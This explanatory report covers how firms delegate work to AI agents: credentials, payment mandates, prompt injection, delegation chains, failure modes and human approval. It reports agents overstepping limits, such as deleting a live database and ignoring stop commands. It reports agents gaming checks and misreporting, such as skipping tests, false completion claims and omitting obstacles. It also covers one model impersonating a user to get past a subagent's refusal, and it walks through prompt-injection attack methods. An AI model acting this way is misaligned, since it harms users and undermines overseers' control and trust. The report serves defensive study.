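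If an agent has its own credentials, the firm can make them narrow and short-lived, and can revoke them without locking out the employee. BNY's digital employees, for example, have their own logins. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, includes a sample credential for an email assistant. The credential names the user who delegated the work, gives the purpose, and expires 24 hours after issue. It allows the assistant to read email, draft email and view the calendar, but not to send email, so a mail service that enforced it would block any message the model tried to send.

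Existing login systems only partly support this. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets a calendar program read a traveller's airline bookings without the airline password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), firms that apply it to agents unchanged either let the agent impersonate the user or give it a key that grants too much access. A newer arrangement, on-behalf-of, avoids the impersonation. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's and receives a new one that names both separately, so the service can distinguish an employee's agent from the employee.

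South and colleagues extend OAuth 2.0 and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, into a full procedure for authenticated delegation. It lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token stating who the user is.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets a token with its own identifier, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
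3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, states what the agent may do, and says when the permission expires or how to revoke it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, for example a travel site.
5. The service checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the request is within the permitted scope. It then accepts or refuses the request, and can record it for a later audit.

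The procedure has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the identity provider can see which services an agent visits. The user also depends on the travel site to enforce the limits. Even when everything works, the tokens prove only that the user authorised the agent to book flights, and the agent may still book the wrong one.

A firm shouldn't leave other credentials where the agent can find them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some of the environments it used to train Claude Fable 5.1 in computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the behaviour then spread to other computer-use environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

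### Authority to spend money

South and colleagues advise against putting a credit card number and a budget in the prompt of an agent that buys things. The budget is then only an instruction, and an error or an attack could lead the agent to ignore it. They suggest that the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit itself.

Newer payment schemes make the spending limit part of a signed record. In Google's AP2 protocol, this record is called a mandate, and it authorises an agent to spend money for its principal. A firm could, for example, sign a mandate for up to $1,200 of office chairs. The mandate caps the firm's loss and leaves evidence of what the firm authorised, which neither side can easily deny later. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the purchase from finding a product to checkout. It separates the means of payment from the company that processes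 the payment, and requires cryptographic proof that the buyer authorised it.

Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AP2 could not check whether the seller had delivered what the buyer ordered, hold the money until delivery, or take it back afterwards. If the agent buys twelve unsuitable chairs for $1,150, the purchase is within the mandate and the firm has to arrange a refund with the shop. Whether the purchase binds the firm is a separate legal question.

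### Prompt injection

Signed credentials establish who authorised an agent, but the agent may still use those credentials while following someone else's instructions. In the agent loop described earlier, the harness adds everything the agent reads to the same prompt as the principal's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in an email, web page or document and the agent mistakes it for an instruction from its principal.

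In Anthropic's example, an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and may follow it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

This theft is possible only when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content through which an attacker can reach it, and can send information outside the firm. An email assistant normally meets all three conditions. A firm can separate them by having one agent read incoming mail without being able to send anything, while another sends messages only to approved addresses.

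Separating them doesn't prevent every attack, since an agent that can't send anything could still delete a database. Anthropic points out that browser agents are especially exposed because an attacker might exploit their ability to open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

An agent's own tools can also contain untrusted content. The security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including "skills", which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent. Of the skills it flagged as suspicious, 44% contained instructions to send data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. If an agent keeps a memory between sessions, an injected instruction can stay in it and take effect weeks later. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that security researchers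 have demonstrated this technique but that attackers don't yet use it widely.

#### How often attacks still succeed

Several groups measured the risk in 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least sometimes. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, later built a benchmark from successful attacks, and Anthropic published the September results for its models alongside its own tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to professional tasks from GDPval and includes newer models.

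| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6% of attempts without safeguards, none with them |
| Coding test with a stronger attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% of attempts without a filter for injections, 12.8% with one |
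| FrontierBreach | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |

The same model can look almost immune or very vulnerable, depending on the attacker. In the coding test, an automated attacker had trained on the 40 test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions. The browser test used attacks developed against an older model. None succeeded in 110 scenarios, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% of such scenarios.

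The results also depend on which model answers. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cybersecurity risk, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Before Anthropic added the filter for injections, all the successful attacks in the stronger coding test were against Opus 4.8. A firm that chooses an agent for its resistance to injection should therefore ask which other models may do part of the work.

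Anthropic sells the agents it tests, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise low attack success rates, while PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and has a reason to emphasise high ones. They agree that the risk is not zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But the stronger coding attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in all 40 scenarios, even with the filter on. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

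Even so, agents have become more resistant to attacks. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of work, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, though the two tests may have used different attacks.

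#### What the defences do

A warning in the prompt is the easiest defence to add and one of the weakest. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a warning reduced an attacker's estimated chance of succeeding within ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%. Two versions of a monitor that enforced rules outside the model reduced it to 30.7% and 7.7%. The experiment used a very small model and the figures are partly modelled, so the size of the difference may not apply to current agents. Enforcing rules outside the model is probably still more effective for them, because injected text can make a model ignore a warning but can't change a rule that other software enforces.

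Filters that scan incoming text can stop attacks, but they may also keep an agent from finishing its work. PromptGuard discards any document it flags, including the information the agent needed. In one test, an agent using it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). Another filter, PIGuard, stopped all the fixed attacks in *AutoDojo* (2026), but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A firm should therefore measure how much work an agent completes with its defences on, as well as how many attacks it resists.

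Developers can also train a model to resist attacks. Help Net Security describes PIPETTE, a method that collects attacks of different kinds and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the agent finished slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 especially difficult cases.

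Anthropic combines a layer that inspects what the agent reads with one that blocks dangerous actions before they take effect, so an attack has to get past both. This combination produced the browser result with no successful attacks.

How precisely the user specifies a task affects security too. *AutoDojo* sorted banking tasks by how much they left for the agent to decide. On an older model without defences, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the task left the action open, 23.2% when the action was partly specified and 13.9% when it was fully specified. An agent told to do whatever a landlord's letter requires has to take instructions from the letter, part of which an attacker may have written. If the user instead tells the agent to pay $900 to a named account, it has no reason to follow any other payment instruction.

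No defence stops every attack, so a firm should set permissions assuming that the agent will eventually follow a malicious instruction. Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions to replace a supplier's bank details. If the accounting system blocks that change for the agent's login, the attack fails even if the agent follows the instructions.

### When an agent delegates to other agents

An agent may pass parts of its task to other agents, which can do the same. The principal then depends on agents it never chose and may not know about. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., February 2026) proposes a framework for these chains of delegation.

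In the framework, the delegating agent first divides the task into parts that someone can verify. Other agents or people bid for the parts, and a contract sets how the work will be tested and reported and the terms for cancelling it. Each agent passes on only the access the next one needs. If a part fails, the system can automatically reassign it to another agent if it is reversible, but if it is irreversible and important, the work stops or goes to a person.

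Suppose agent A delegates to agent B, which delegates to agent C. A usually can't observe C directly, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed report. A then checks both B's own work and the report. B also answers to A for C's mistakes. To stop responsibility from disappearing in a long chain, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, the company behind the agent would have to take on this liability.

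The paper reports no experiments, so the framework as a whole is an untested proposal. Some ingredients are much older, including auctions in which programs bid for tasks, which date from 1980. The paper also compares its requirements with protocols already in use, including MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, through which agents find and message one another:

| Part of the framework | Proposal | What the protocols offered in February 2026 |
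|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Bids, followed by a contract | A2A lists agents' abilities and prices but has no structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability. |
| Authority | Each agent passes on less access than it has | MCP has no built-in way to restrict a tool to, for example, reading only. |
| Monitoring | Signed reports at an agreed level of detail | A2A sends progress updates but has no standard place for a chain of signatures. |
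| Completion | Payment only after verification, with a process for disputes | A2A accepts a task marked as complete without further checks. |
| Responsibility | Liability firebreaks | AP2 can cap spending, but MCP doesn't deal with liability. |

This checking costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues would skip it for short, low-stakes tasks. They also expect some agents to game a reputation system by accepting only easy work.

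South and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard against agents misinterpreting their permissions. A project-management agent that needs financial data would send an accounting agent the request and a description of what the user has allowed. The accounting agent would reply with its precise interpretation of those permissions, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, and the user or the project-management agent would approve it before the work begins.

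*AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely used token carried a verifiable record of the whole chain, so an agent far down the chain may have only another agent's message as evidence that the principal agreed. In a case Anthropic found in its own offices, Fable 5.1 asked a subagent to post a code review, and the subagent refused because the request had not come directly from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and began its instruction by claiming to be the user, giving the user's name. A token signed by the user would have let the second subagent check the claim. Anthropic says its monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

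## How delegated work goes wrong

Clear instructions and narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't guarantee that it will do the job properly. Some failures are obvious, such as when an agent stops halfway. Others can stay hidden for weeks because the work looks finished and the agent's report leaves out the part that failed.

### What users report

The largest collection of these failures comes from Reddit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight communities that discuss AI agents and language models. The researchers sorted 120 posts by hand, then used a language model to look for failures their categories missed. This produced 23 categories in seven groups. An automated classifier applied the categories to every post and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a comparison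 with human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the classifier's labels were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common category in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (1,017) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (863) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting what the agent did (679) |
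| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (498) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows (237) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The group has only one category (163) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The group has only one category: passing a check without achieving its purpose (127) |

These figures are shares of complaints, so a firm can't use them to estimate how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many tasks these users delegated, and people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a task that went well. The communities also focus heavily on coding.

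Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced that failure and how serious and noticeable it was. Of the 17 who rated agents that run on without progress, 11 had experienced it, but only one of the 14 who rated agents that expose information had. Even if the 17 were a random sample of such users, the true share for the first failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 86%. That figure also counts people who have ever had the problem, not the share of tasks affected.

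Participants expected the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. They rated bypassing a security control the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5. When the researchers asked for an example before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. A manager who only asks staff whether the agent has caused problems will therefore miss many of them.

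Participants also described how they recovered. One compared the files before and after the agent's work, discarded all the changes and made the correction by hand. Another stopped an agent that was adding unnecessary features, left its work out of the project and now agrees on the scope before allowing any coding. Rewriting the instructions was the most common long-term remedy, making up 36% of those described by people who had experienced a failure. These people tended to change permissions after an agent exceeded its authority, and to check results by hand after a misleading report.

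### Sorting failures by cause

Mittal and colleagues sort failures by which of the user's expectations the agent broke. To prevent a failure, a firm also needs to know how it arose, which gives a different set of types:

| Type of failure | Nearest categories in the study | Failures | Where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | Planning failure; deceptive optimisation | 244 | The study puts these in separate groups, though in both the agent misses what the user wanted. |
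| Exceeding authority | Five of the six autonomy categories | 956 | The sixth is asking permission too often, which is the opposite problem. |
| Poor professional judgement | Unwarranted confidence; agreeing with a mistaken user | 327 | The study excludes tasks that were simply too hard for the model, so it leaves out much bad judgement. |
| Stopping early | Premature termination | 301 | The study groups this with agents that run too long. |
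| Losing track | None | – | The study records the result, such as a broken instruction, and not the lost information behind it. |
| Misleading reports | Four misrepresentation categories; self-evaluation bias | 1,181 | The study includes agents that wrongly deny having a tool. |

These categories cover fewer than half of the 6,623 failures. Most of the rest are ignored instructions, departures from an agreed plan, and wasted time or money. An ignored instruction can belong to any of several types, depending on why the agent ignored it.

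### Misread intent

An agent misreads intent when it picks the wrong interpretation of an ambiguous request, or when it follows the wording but misses the purpose. The first sign is often a plan that solves a slightly different problem. One Reddit user spent a long time reviewing plans that kept adding unnecessary parts, including a new email service when the project already had one.

If an agent works towards a score, its failures may at first look like success to a manager who checks only the score. One company measured its support agent by how quickly it resolved customers' tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. In another case, a user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

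Newer models may follow instructions better. The share of failures in the adherence group, which includes ignored instructions and bad plans, fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months of posts. But the share could also have fallen because complaints about termination and resources increased. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models improved and users responded by delegating larger tasks.

### Exceeding authority

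This failure can happen only when an agent's technical access is wider than its permission. When the permitted route is blocked or slow, the agent takes another that the principal has forbidden or never considered. The first sign is usually a change somewhere the task didn't mention. In one of the study's scenarios, based on real posts, an agent that was allowed to edit only one folder ran a command that gave it write access to a settings file elsewhere.

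#### The Replit database

The best-known case involves Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying it and posting about his experience. According to SFist (2025), he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

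The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still run commands on the live database. It did so without permission and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), which cited Lemkin's posts. Lemkin said it also produced false reports and invented user data. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and run the commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

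The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, and he might have lost it for good if he had believed that. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that the changes couldn't be undone, but it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin eventually tried the rollback and got his data back.

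Masad wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Development is where programmers try out changes, and production is the live system. If the agent's login had worked only on a copy of the database, the same command would have destroyed only test data. A read-only login to the live database would have enforced the freeze whatever the model did.

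#### Whether newer models do this less

The Replit case shows that an agent can break a freeze, but not how often agents do so. OpenAI's tests of related behaviour showed both worsening and improvement in 2026. OpenAI reported in GPT-5.6's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that it was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. OpenAI later built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and measures whether it oversteps its limits. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in deployment, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped them 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

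Newer models still misbehave, though less often in OpenAI's simulations. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra's successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, according to the launch announcement. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave worse in real work than it did in the tests.

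### Poor professional judgement

An agent can follow every instruction and still make a decision that a competent person in the field would not. The result often looks reasonable to people outside the field, as it did in the Epoch AI experiment where a badly chosen token budget produced a false finding. The first sign of the mistake may be an objection from a specialist or customer, or a financial loss.

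#### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* is an unusually detailed record of delegated work going wrong. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, had to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes, message customers, set prices and order stock by email. Andon Labs stocked the shelves and played the wholesaler, so the agent's emails never reached outside companies.

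Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for harmful ones, but it was a poor shopkeeper:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
- It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without researching their cost and sold them at a loss.
- Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube.
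- For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that it had invented.

The shop lost money. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. The checkout system could have limited the losses by refusing any price below cost, and a fixed payment address would have kept customers from sending money to the wrong account.

By December, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second phase had used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and the business had grown to three cities. Anthropic also changed the tools and procedures:

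| Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prices below cost and unrealistic delivery times | The agent always saw what it had paid for an item, and had to research price and delivery before answering a request. | Prices and waiting times rose, and weeks with a loss became rare. |
| Discounts and free goods | A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and approved financial decisions. | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. |
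| Customers who might not pay | The agent could create payment links. | It could collect the money before ordering. |

Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the most effective changes. Seymour Cash helped less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It also ran on the same model as Claudius, and agents that share a model are likely to share weaknesses. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

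The agents still showed some bad judgement. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The staff and reporters were trying to trick it, so these results are more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting an ordinary shop's losses.

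In its own 2026 project, Andon Labs gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a real shop in San Francisco with two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles, made scheduling mistakes and told callers that it had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell (Resident, *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules*, 2026). The shop was still losing money in September. Luna could spend more than the agent in Project Vend and could affect people's jobs, so the same kinds of mistakes had larger consequences.

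### Stopping early

The basic agent loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, so an agent may stop after the easy part or hand the rest back to the user. The first sign is an incomplete result or a closing message that lists remaining steps.

Participants in the Reddit study rated stopping early as one of the least serious failures, at 2.35 out of 5. They can usually see what is missing and tell the agent to continue. Stopping early is more serious when the agent describes partial work as complete. A manager can catch this by specifying the expected number of items in advance. If the backlog has 140 invoices, a folder with 90 packets is clearly unfinished. An instruction to "research our competitors" gives no number, so a manager might accept a report on four companies without knowing that the agent had found nine.

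Reddit users complained more than three times as often about agents that run on without progress as about agents that stop early. One agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A firm can make this worse while trying to prevent early stopping. If it keeps sending the agent back to meet a condition that the agent can't meet, the loop continues until it reaches a limit on time, money or attempts.

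There is no good evidence that newer models less often quit before finishing a task. OpenAI's agents now complete more of the long tasks that researchers give them, but their completion rates don't separate quitting early from other causes of failure.

### Losing track over long work

When the harness compacts (shortens) the record of a long job, it may leave out a rule, and the agent continues without that rule. The first sign may be that the agent asks a question the principal has already answered or does something an early instruction prohibited.

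#### OpenClaw and the inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that ran on her own computer. She published her account with screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduces:

1. Yue had used the agent on a small test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well.
2. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".
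3. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. According to Yue, her instruction was lost in the process.
4. The agent began moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except for messages on a list of ones to keep.
5. At 6:00 pm she asked from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept issuing commands to clear the old mail.
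6. She ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes.

The agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It later admitted breaking her instruction and promised not to do so again (International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*). Such a promise has no effect on later sessions unless the agent saves it somewhere it will read again, and compaction could remove it just as it removed the original instruction.

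The compaction explanation comes from Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already deleted the standing instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but told other users she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why her later messages, which she sent while the agent was already deleting, failed to stop it.

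The agent could do this harm only because it had permission to delete emails. Yue wanted only suggestions, which an agent with read-only access could have provided. A limit of, say, 20 deletions an hour would have given her time to reach the computer. The weeks of success on the test inbox were misleading because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A firm that tests an agent only on short jobs would miss the same problem.

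The Replit and OpenClaw cases would fall into the same category under Mittal and colleagues' scheme, since both agents ignored an instruction to wait for approval. If Yue's instruction was no longer in the prompt, rewording it would not have helped. Repeating it in a file that the harness adds to every prompt might have helped, but only a restriction on the mail account would have been certain to work.

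#### Other lapses in long tasks

Claudius also lost track, but less destructively. An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days. At the end of March 2025, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this episode, and cites it as an example of how unpredictable models can be over long periods.

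Newer models still have this problem. In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). One case can't show whether such lapses have become rarer.

### Reports that overstate success or omit obstacles

The basic agent loop has no step that compares an agent's final report with what happened. The models tested on Zapier's AutomationBench usually declared success even on tasks they had failed, so a message saying "done" is weak evidence of success. One Reddit user's agent reported updating 15 files but left one unchanged. Agents can also misstate the condition of a system, as when Replit's agent said that recovery was impossible. An agent may also wrongly deny having a tool, which leads the user to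 do work by hand that the agent could have done. Participants rated that as a minor problem, probably because the user can see the refusal.

Omitting an obstacle is harder to detect than making a false claim, because every sentence in the report may be true. In November 2026 OpenAI found that its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles" in their reports, according to a passage of the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception".

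Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions, according to the announcement. A firm that uses the same models through its own software may have to write similar instructions. For the invoice agent, the firm could require the report to begin with a list of every document the agent couldn't find, open or finish.

#### Why a silent omission costs more

Suppose the agent can't open six of the 140 invoices in the backlog. If it reports this, a clerk finds better copies in perhaps half an hour. If it instead fills in the six packets with amounts from the purchase orders and doesn't mention it, all 140 packets look alike. A clerk who checks 20 at random has a 39% chance of picking none of the six.

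The firm might then pay the wrong amounts and hear about it from a supplier weeks later. In the earlier invented example, repairing a visible failure cost $200, while a hidden error cost $5,000.

Once the firm discovers one omission, the rest of the work also becomes less useful, because the firm no longer knows which packets came from real invoices. The clerk has to check all 140, including the 134 that were correct. If the agent had listed the six, the clerk would have had much less reason to doubt the others.

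An instruction to list obstacles works only if the model follows it, but the harness can record every file the agent tried to open and whether each attempt succeeded. A simple program could compare that record with the finished packets and flag the six before anyone approved a payment.

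## Supervising an agent and checking its work

An agent's report can leave out what went wrong, so someone has to look at the work itself. Checking all of it can cost more than delegation saves. A principal therefore has to choose where to look, and can combine several forms of oversight:

| Form | What it can catch | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A harmful action before it takes effect | An interruption for every request, while the agent waits | People approve out of habit, or the request hides what makes the action harmful. |
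| Watching and interrupting | An agent that is stuck or heading the wrong way | Attention for as long as the agent runs | The person looks away, or the agent acts faster than the person can react. |
| Reviewing the finished work | Errors that show in the result | Skilled time for every result | Plausible work passes, and some damage may already be done. |
| Checking a sample | A problem that keeps recurring | Time in proportion to the sample | Most individual errors fall outside the sample. |
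| Using a second AI system as reviewer | Forbidden or risky actions, in any volume | Computing and some false alarms | It misjudges what the principal wanted, or has the same weaknesses as the agent. |

### Oversight in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions to show how people supervise agents. The paper combines Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, with a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, which it can see only in isolation. Claude classified the records, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

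At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on fully automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used Claude Code around ten times. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

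Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand lasts that long, but a person who leaves the desk during one can miss a lot of the agent's work.

Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moments.

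Anthropic attributes the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something needs correcting. Among the company's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The same figures could also describe people who have stopped paying attention, because Anthropic counted interruptions, not the errors that users caught or missed. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad command when the prompt appears. After turning the prompts off, the same person has to interrupt Claude to stop it, so interruptions would rise even if the person were no more watchful than before. Some interruptions also had little to do with errors, such as the 17% in which Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

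Newer figures partly support both readings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Users seem to apply their judgement to plans and very little to single commands. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though, because most commands are safe. To test for carelessness, an experimenter has to plant a dangerous command and see whether users approve it.

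### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

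This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many harmless requests stop reading them. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers working on their own code might do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer that it sells as part of the product.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because reviewers get fatigued. A reviewer who gets five requests a day may read each one, but one who gets 300 will probably approve the harmful one along with the rest. It is therefore best for an agent to request approval for only some of the actions that carry risk.

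Some users turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompting, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A product that treats it as permission for similar actions in future could therefore do things the user doesn't want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

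Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It can affect reviewers who aren't tired, so taking breaks won't fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI.

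### What the approver can see

Even an attentive person can't judge an action if the approval request leaves out the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show that the report contains rows the user wanted to keep private.

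In one study, 80 volunteers tested four kinds of prompt, with 20 volunteers for each kind. Every volunteer made decisions about six legitimate actions and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
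| These details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

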